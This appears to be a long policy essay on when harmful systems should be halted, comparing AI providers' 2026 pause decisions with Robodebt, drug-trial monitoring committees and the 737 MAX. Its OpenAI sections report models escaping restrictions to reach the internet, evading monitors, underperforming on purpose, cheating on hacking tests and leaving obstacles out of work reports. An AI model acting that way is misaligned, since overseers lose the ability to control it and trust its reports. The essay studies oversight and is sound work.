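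Answers are probably years away. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined *Raine* with eleven other suits and put them on hold until a judge took over. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that by July there were about two dozen suits, lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years. The judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* how eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October, and families and other private plaintiffs filed more.

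Courts can eventually make this kind of finding. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a minor through the design of their platforms, and the judge upheld the verdict in June 2026. Meta expects to overturn it on appeal.

### Robodebt: the money came back

Australia's Robodebt scheme has been through the whole process of judging harm after the event. From 2015 the government used an automated method to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The method took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while she was out of work. The government then demanded that she either disprove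 the debt or pay it.

The debts were shown to be false fairly quickly. A member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled in early 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor stopped. In November 2019 it stopped relying on averaging alone, and the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful. When the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the amount unlawfully demanded from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion. The government refunded the A$751 million it had collected and added A$112 million, in effect to compensate people for the time they had gone without the money.

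The refunds were close to a complete repair if judged by compensation alone, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found a great deal of harm that they had not repaired. The scheme made many people feel like criminals, and "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The Commission described fear, shame, financial hardship and damage to mental health. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after learning of debts.

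The Commission did not recommend a general compensation scheme for these harms. People's experiences varied too much to fit a simple set of categories, and assessing everyone individually would have been very expensive to administer. The Commission suggested that raising benefit rates would be a better use of the money. Even with full legal powers and plenty of time, the inquiry did not think it practical to judge, person by person, which harms had lasted.

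Foreseeability was easier to judge because written records showed what officials had been told. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law. But most of this evidence became public only through the Commission, years after the first settlement. Victims used the new evidence to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million.

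If the government had waited for the Commission's findings before halting the scheme, it would have run for another three and a half years. The tribunal's 2017 ruling was enough to justify a pause. The ruling did not address permanent harm, but demanding money from hundreds of thousands of poor people on a possibly unlawful basis was bound to cause some.

### Can a harm be "provisionally irreversible"?

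Reviewers could avoid the delay by applying the rule suggested earlier and declaring doubtful cases provisionally irreversible until someone shows otherwise. Medicine already works like this in places, for example with the WHO-UMC's conditional category. The EU AI Act also sets a low threshold for reporting, requiring a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with its system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link".

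A provisional finding can become permanent if nobody reviews it. Doctors may disagree about a psychological injury for years, and meanwhile the system stays off. The finding therefore needs an expiry date. If it expires after six months, someone who has recovered by then would no longer be counted, and someone still too ill to work would count as irreversibly harmed, even if they might recover in year five.

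It also needs an entry test, because otherwise every customer complaint would qualify. The seriousness criteria from drug trials would work for injuries to health: death, a danger of death, a hospital stay or a significant disability. Somebody would have to write equivalents for other harms, such as the loss of a home or the spread of an intimate image. The test should also require a reasonable possibility that the system contributed, based on what it did and not only on when the harm happened.

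It makes sense to split the burden of proof. Whoever asks for a halt should have to show serious harm and a reasonable possibility that the system contributed to it. The provider should then have to show that the harm is reversible or that its system played no part. The provider holds the logs, test results and records of earlier complaints, while a victim may have only a phone, which the parents of a victim who has died may be unable to unlock. If the evidence is unclear, that should count against the side that could have collected it.

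A provider could fairly object that nobody can prove a negative, least of all about someone's state of mind. With 1,400 expected suicides a week among its users, OpenAI could never show that ChatGPT contributed to none of them. A single provisional finding should therefore lead to a limited response, such as a close examination or a restriction on the kind of conversation involved. A broader halt should require a cluster of such findings or evidence that a fault affects many users.

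Claimants should still have to prove their case to establish blame and win compensation. If a provisional finding could serve as evidence of fault in a lawsuit, every provider would fight it from the start, and halting a system would take as long as a trial. American law already keeps air crash investigators' conclusions out of damages suits.

Whether this works depends on how often the provisional findings prove right, which a provider or regulator could measure within a year. If one in three of the people concerned is still badly affected after six months, the halts were probably justified, but if only one in 200 is, the entry test is too loose.

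## What can an outside review panel add?

AI providers that judge their own systems face the same conflict of interest as drug companies that test their own products. Clinical trials deal with it by giving the accumulating results to a data monitoring committee. Several AI companies have recently let outsiders do part of a similar job.

### How a data monitoring committee works

A committee usually has three to seven members. At least one is a statistician, most of the others are doctors who know the disease or the likely side effects, and some committees include an ethicist or a patients' representative. None of them works for the sponsor, which is the company or institute that runs the trial. Before any results arrive, the committee and the sponsor agree on a written charter that sets out when the committee meets, what it sees, which statistical boundaries guide it and how it votes.

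In most trials the patients, doctors and sponsor don't know who is getting which treatment. A separate statistician compares the groups and shows the results only to the committee. The sponsor's staff may attend the first part of a meeting to report on recruitment and answer questions, but they leave before the members discuss the results. Afterwards the committee tells the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, usually without giving any figures.

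The panel can only make a recommendation, but a sponsor that ignored it would have to explain to regulators and ethics boards why it was enrolling patients against the advice of the only people who had seen the data.

The sponsor usually picks the committee's members and pays their fees, so the committee's independence depends heavily on the sponsor not seeing the data. A sponsor that doesn't know about a bad result can't pressure the committee over it. AI providers, by contrast, own the logs and see them first.

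Most evidence on how well these committees perform comes from individual cases. In 1989 a committee halted part of an American trial of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that doctors were already prescribing to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. Of 730 patients on the drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. In 2006 a committee told Pfizer that 82 patients had died on its new cholesterol drug, torcetrapib, compared with 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped developing the drug the same day.

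A committee can also object when a sponsor misdescribes the results. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's committee objected to the company and to the government institute overseeing the trial, saying the figure relied on outdated data. The institute made the complaint public the next day, and AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76%. The correction was small, but the committee was able to get it because it could complain to a public body.

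### A committee that let the trial continue

The best-known contested decision comes from VIGOR, a trial of Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. The trial began in 1999 and gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen, to test whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. Vioxx went on sale in the United States in May that year, so for most of the trial the committee was monitoring a drug already in use.

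By November, 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. If the drugs had been equally safe, a difference this large would have occurred by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. In December the committee heard that the risk was still about twice as high on rofecoxib. It voted to continue the trial and asked Merck to prepare a plan for analysing the heart data.

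The decision could be defended. Nobody in the trial received a placebo, so the difference in heart attacks might have arisen because rofecoxib was causing them or because naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. Rofecoxib was also preventing about half of the serious stomach problems, and the trial had only a few months left. But under either explanation, patients on rofecoxib were having more heart trouble than they would have had on naproxen.

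Documents from later lawsuits showed that the committee's chairman and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck shares. Shortly before the trial ended, he also agreed to advise the company for 12 days at $5,000 a day. These ties made the vote much harder to defend, though they don't prove that money influenced it.

The final count was 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib (Vioxx) and 4 on naproxen. The published article reported only 17 of the 20, because Merck had stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen and kept selling Vioxx until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug worldwide. About a week earlier, the committee for another, placebo-controlled trial had recommended stopping that trial.

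A panel that oversees a chatbot will run into the same difficulty. It may see more suicidal crises than expected among heavy users but be unable to tell whether the chatbot causes them or people in distress use it more. VIGOR suggests that the charter should specify in advance what happens when the harm is clear but its cause is not, since the panel is otherwise likely to wait.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

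In October 2026 Anthropic gave desks, company computers and access to internal systems to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like". The six can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them. Other evaluators have weaker terms; SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

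Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

In an earlier project, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic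 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR also checked whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own early-warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use inside the company in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most halting conditions don't allow an outsider to examine a trigger and publicly question the company's reading of it, as METR did here. But METR's opinion has no formal effect, because Anthropic still decides whether the trigger has been met.

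### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes the work of four outside organisations. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

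In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce has six weeks and takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

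The assessors also depend on staff to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

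Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but with a halting condition, the public might learn that a threshold was crossed only after the system has kept running for weeks.

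Outsiders can learn a good deal about models before release from these arrangements, but little about harm to users. OpenAI's assessments concentrate on training and internal use, while METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data. If a chatbot were giving customers dangerous medical advice, neither group of reviewers could easily count the cases.

OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The White House said in December that the six signatories had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The Accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own auditors.

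### Who can order a halt?

The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned statement of the facts. The Commission can then investigate, demand information and eventually order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The panel cannot order a restriction or withdrawal itself, but unlike the assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic, it advises an authority that can.

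OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The commitments cover releases, so it is unclear what power the committee has over a model already in use.

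Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could halt a model only indirectly. Its trustees hold no shares in the company but have the right to choose a majority of its directors, who could instruct the company to switch a model off. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

| Panel | Can it publish? | Can it halt a system in use? | Who can end its role? |
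|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Rarely during the trial | No, it recommends | Sponsor, at some cost to its credibility |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, with redactions | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | Yes, with more restrictions | No | OpenAI; the pilots are also short |
| EU scientific panel | It alerts the AI Office | No, but the Commission can | EU lawmakers |
| OpenAI's safety committee | No stated duty | Unclear; it can halt a release | The foundation's board |
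| Anthropic's Trust | No stated duty | No, it chooses directors | A large majority of shareholders |

### Panels that companies overrode

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, set up an ethics board in 2018 and the following year took its advice not to put facial recognition on police body cameras. In 2022 the board spent months considering a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and voted 8 to 4 against it. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive responded by announcing a plan for Taser drones in schools, a much bigger project than the trial the board had just rejected. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days.

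The board had no formal power, but its members got the result they had voted for by resigning. Public resignation is a real threat, but a panel can use it only once. It also works best on a company that cares about its reputation and has announced its plans, and a company running a faulty system usually hasn't announced any.

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, drafted by a former Google DeepMind researcher, is designed to make a review panel harder to ignore. The seven-member panel would judge whether government contracts complied with limits on military and surveillance uses. It could not block a contract, but all AI staff would receive a yearly report showing how often leaders had overruled it. Changing or dissolving the panel would require 30 days' notice and disclosure of its outstanding findings. Two seats are reserved for the company's sales side, which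 is meant to win over likely opponents. This would also give a vote to people with a commercial interest, although they could not judge their own deals.

An outside panel is also less effective if employees are afraid to talk to it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all been closely involved in METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Korbak said the stated problem was how they had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The three accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, while OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

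Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company needs rules about secrets, and a legitimate purpose doesn't excuse every breach of them. But an employee deciding whether to tell an assessor about a worrying test result now has a strong reason to keep quiet, as the three researchers warned in a letter. A data monitoring committee hardly depends on employees' courage, because the statistician sends it the results directly. An AI panel needs either a similar feed of data or a written guarantee that staff may speak to it in confidence.

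### Slow, dependent and unelected?

Data monitoring committees often meet only every few months. The contract framework's schedule is faster, but it still allows ten working days for a review, with a possible extension. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would cause about 420 serious harms during a two-week review at the unacceptable rate from the earlier example, 3 per 100,000 conversations. A panel therefore should not be the only body able to stop a fast-moving harm. But many harmful systems run for years, as Robodebt did, and a two-week review is short by comparison.

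Capture is a more serious worry, and payment is only part of it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees for its evaluations, though it uses access and computing credits from AI companies. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR still could not meet an accountant's standard of independence. Some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

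METR disclosed those ties itself, and a company preparing to sell shares is unlikely to have chosen to publish METR's November findings. Both facts are some evidence against capture. The possibility of revocation is still a problem, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its next report without noticing. Fixed terms, and members chosen by someone other than the company, would reduce that risk.

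Panels also need the company's data and enough time to read it. METR and a partner organisation had six days on site, over three visits, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence a halt would depend on. This would solve the problem of refused access, but somebody would still have to pay for enough people to review the evidence.

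Even with full access, experts may not agree on what the evidence means. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence to be public so that standards can develop. Her objection applies much less to wrong bills or dangerous medical answers, because trained reviewers can count them.

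Outside review panels are unelected, and it would be strange for six researchers to decide alone whether hundreds of millions of people may use a service. The executives who now make that decision are also unelected, and they have money at stake. One answer is to let a legislature or regulator set the tolerable level of harm and ask the panel only whether the harm has exceeded it.

### Decide, certify or review?

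A panel could make the halting decision itself. In the experiments with executives, bringing in a new decision-maker worked best, which supports this approach. But the panel would have to weigh the harm from the system against the harm a halt would do to everyone who relies on it, often while knowing less about the service than its operators do. Members who expected blame for an unnecessary halt might also hesitate until the evidence was overwhelming, as the VIGOR committee did.

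Reviewing decisions afterwards is easier and suits emergencies, because the provider can act within minutes and explain itself later. But this kind of review alone protects only the next group of users. The panel also can't examine a halt that nobody considered, unless it looks at the warnings the provider dismissed as well as the halts the provider carried out.

The most promising job for a panel is to certify the trigger by checking whether the measurement is sound and whether the result has crossed the threshold. A rule written in advance would then determine what happens next. Suppose the electricity supplier's reviewers report 8 wrong answers in a day's 500 conversations, and a panel that re-reads the same conversations finds 12. The panel's count exceeds the limit of 10, so the supplier switches off the billing answers. The head of customer service could overrule the panel only by publishing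 a reason the same day.

The panel would still have some discretion, because somebody has to decide whether an ambiguous answer was wrong. But it would no longer be weighing the supplier's revenue against its customers' losses during a crisis. If a fault could kill someone within hours, the supplier should stop the system and let the panel check the evidence afterwards. No AI company has yet given an outside panel the certifying role for a system in use, so the case for doing so rests on experience in medicine and on the weaknesses of the current arrangements.

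## When did systems come close to a stopping point and keep running?

In a near-trigger case, the evidence came close to a stopping point that someone had stated beforehand or custom had set, and there is a record of the decision to continue. The electricity supplier's decision is hardest on days when reviewers find nine or ten wrong answers, whereas nobody would dispute stopping at thirty.

These records are a biased sample. The public rarely hears about it when a company comes close to its limit, continues and nothing goes wrong. Inquiries publish the documents when people have died, which makes continuing look worse than it usually is. Companies also announce pauses more readily than decisions to continue. Many of the AI cases concern training or internal use, so they are only indirect evidence of how a company would treat a service with customers.

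### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI has left the fullest record. Astra is its name for its most capable line of models.

| 2026 | Decision | Stage | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July | Suspend a long-running model, then restore limited access | Internal use | Fresh judgement |
| July–August | Pause some training for two weeks | Development | An incident |
| 7 August | Pause the Astra work that lacked new security controls | Development and internal use | A published threshold, applied in doubt |
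| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | Development | New security requirements |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | Public use | A published standard that OpenAI judged for itself |
| September | Pause work on the most capable models | Development and internal use | An incident |
| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release | An unpublished bar |
| 17 November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | Public use | Fresh judgement |

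The first case involved a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's staff were already using it when it began to do things the company's tests had not checked for, and OpenAI suspended access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor and gave staff limited access again.

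The attack on Hugging Face in July led to a wider halt. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided task by task what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

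### "Cannot rule out"

A published threshold came into play on 7 August. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal

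OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. No earlier model had gone beyond High, the level below.

The definition contains no numbers, so experts had to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected those systems must be. OpenAI acted before it was certain, which is sensible when the possible harm is severe.

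OpenAI's framework commits it to halting development at Critical, but the company paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI could argue that it kept its commitment because it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. It could also point out that the commitment applies only until it has specified the safeguards, which is easier than having them all in place.

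Eleven days later, many tasks and the largest planned training run were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also sets out a much more exact rule for research. If the company's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

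### Releasing a Critical model

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. By then OpenAI had restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra to the public.

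The framework allows a Critical model to be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence that Astra's safeguards met this standard. When testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to ask for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

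A refusal rate of 91.5% is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, including filters and a stricter setting for suspicious accounts. It also initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

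Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which counted against release because monitoring was one of the safeguards meant to make the release acceptable. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors catching it, and when they told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the testers had asked for this behaviour, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

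OpenAI added a small halting condition to the public service. A monitor stops a task if it detects signs that Astra is doing something unauthorised. People using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, while tasks running through other companies' software simply stop. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A provider can tolerate many more false alarms if each one stops a single task rather than the whole service.

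### The stop that did not happen by itself

On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's restrictions and reached a chatbot on the public internet. Monitoring raised an alert, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the August rule applied to this alert, they should have settled the matter or paused the run within 30 minutes.

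OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It had relied on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the work was safe enough, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When that assumption proved false, OpenAI stopped the work that depended on it without waiting to find out whether anyone had been hurt, an approach worth copying. It also gave up training that model.

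Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". More concretely, OpenAI also had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own defences again. The agents had escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which doesn't rule out a more difficult route.

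No outsider confirmed that the condition had been met. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

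### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

During the September pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original report did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

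This decision was stricter than the framework's capability levels required, since GPT-6 Astra was already on the market at the Critical level. OpenAI also lost a launch because of it. On the same day, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's framework for producing these documents was still unfinished.

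Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the safety document quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still investigating the cause at launch.

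GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors in some tests, and it was initially easier to jailbreak. OpenAI responded to the jailbreak problem by making the model refuse more high-risk requests, which made it less useful for permitted security work.

GPT-6.2 may well have been much better than GPT-6.1 at reporting its work. But OpenAI never said what standard GPT-6.1 had failed to meet, so nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.2 met that standard or OpenAI lowered it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to staff use to public release. An internal advisory group "may" examine the decision, and a committee of the foundation's board may oversee it.

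### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic came closest to a stopping point with models that its own staff were using. In its August 2026 risk report, the company judged the catastrophic risk from automated AI research to be low, although METR suspected that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a halt, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay also depend on its competitors.

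In November Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models before it had to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the pause would last until the company's filters against misuse improved. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Existing customers keep the models they already have, because the release pause applies to new ones.

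Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities, with lower alert thresholds for models that come close. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, meaning that a version released within months might reach that level. Google kept the model available, tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

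An alert like this requires preparation after a near miss. It works only if the preparations are finished before the critical level is reached. That time can be short. In the Astra case, OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed Critical model in under four weeks.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Nobody yet knows how these decisions will turn out. Aviation and medicine have older cases whose outcomes are known, and both involved products the public was already using.

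In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators usually ground an aircraft type when its design looks dangerous and no fix is ready. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery failures that killed nobody.

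This time the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fault, if not fixed, would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds. A committee of the House of Representatives made the estimate public a year later.

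The estimate of fifteen crashes covered decades of flying by several thousand planes, but only a few hundred were in service at the time. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another such crash in the next four months was very roughly 1%. Someone who believed that number could reasonably have let the aircraft fly for a few more months instead of grounding it.

The weak point was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to react in time. If ten did, the chance of a crash would rise to around 10%. By December, investigators knew of two crews that had faced the fault, on consecutive days in the same aircraft, and one had recovered while the other crashed. Neither had received the new instructions, so their results did not disprove the assumption, but they were a strong reason to test it. The FAA could have done so by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator, with all the alarms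 sounding, before relying on crews to react in time.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. The crew had cut power to the system pushing the nose down, as the instructions required, but could not regain control. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and European regulators did so on 12 March. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes.

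The grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, it needed wiring changes, a test flight, and new software that compares readings from two sensors and cannot keep pushing the nose down. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator.

### A trial that told its participants

The Women's Health Initiative tested a combination of oestrogen and progestin that millions of American women were already taking after menopause. Many doctors believed it prevented heart disease. The trial enrolled 16,608 women, gave about half of them a placebo, and was due to run until 2005.

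An independent board reviewed the results every six months. It used O'Brien–Fleming stopping boundaries, with lower ones for harm than for benefit. By late 1999, after five reviews, it had seen small but consistent increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. None of these increases had crossed the boundary for harm. The board let the trial continue, but in 2000 and again in 2001 it had the women told about the increases and that the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

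At the tenth review, on 31 May 2002, the z-score for breast cancer was 3.19 in the direction of harm, past the stopping boundary of 2.32. A combined index of the main outcomes also pointed towards harm. The board recommended stopping this part of the trial, and in July the investigators announced that it had been halted, about three years before its planned end.

For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, the investigators' 2002 report in the medical journal JAMA found 8 more breast cancers, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 7 more heart attacks or deaths from heart disease, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. At those average rates, the 8,506 women on the hormones would have had about 17 more breast cancers, 17 more strokes, 17 more clots and 15 more heart attacks or deaths from heart disease in the two and a half years between the first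 warning and the halt. They would also have had about 13 fewer colorectal cancers and 11 fewer hip fractures.

Those injuries were serious, and some were permanent. But if the board had stopped the trial in 1999, it would have had only weak evidence about heart disease and no clear answer on breast cancer, and millions of women outside the trial would probably have kept taking the pills.

### Which reasons for continuing were good ones?

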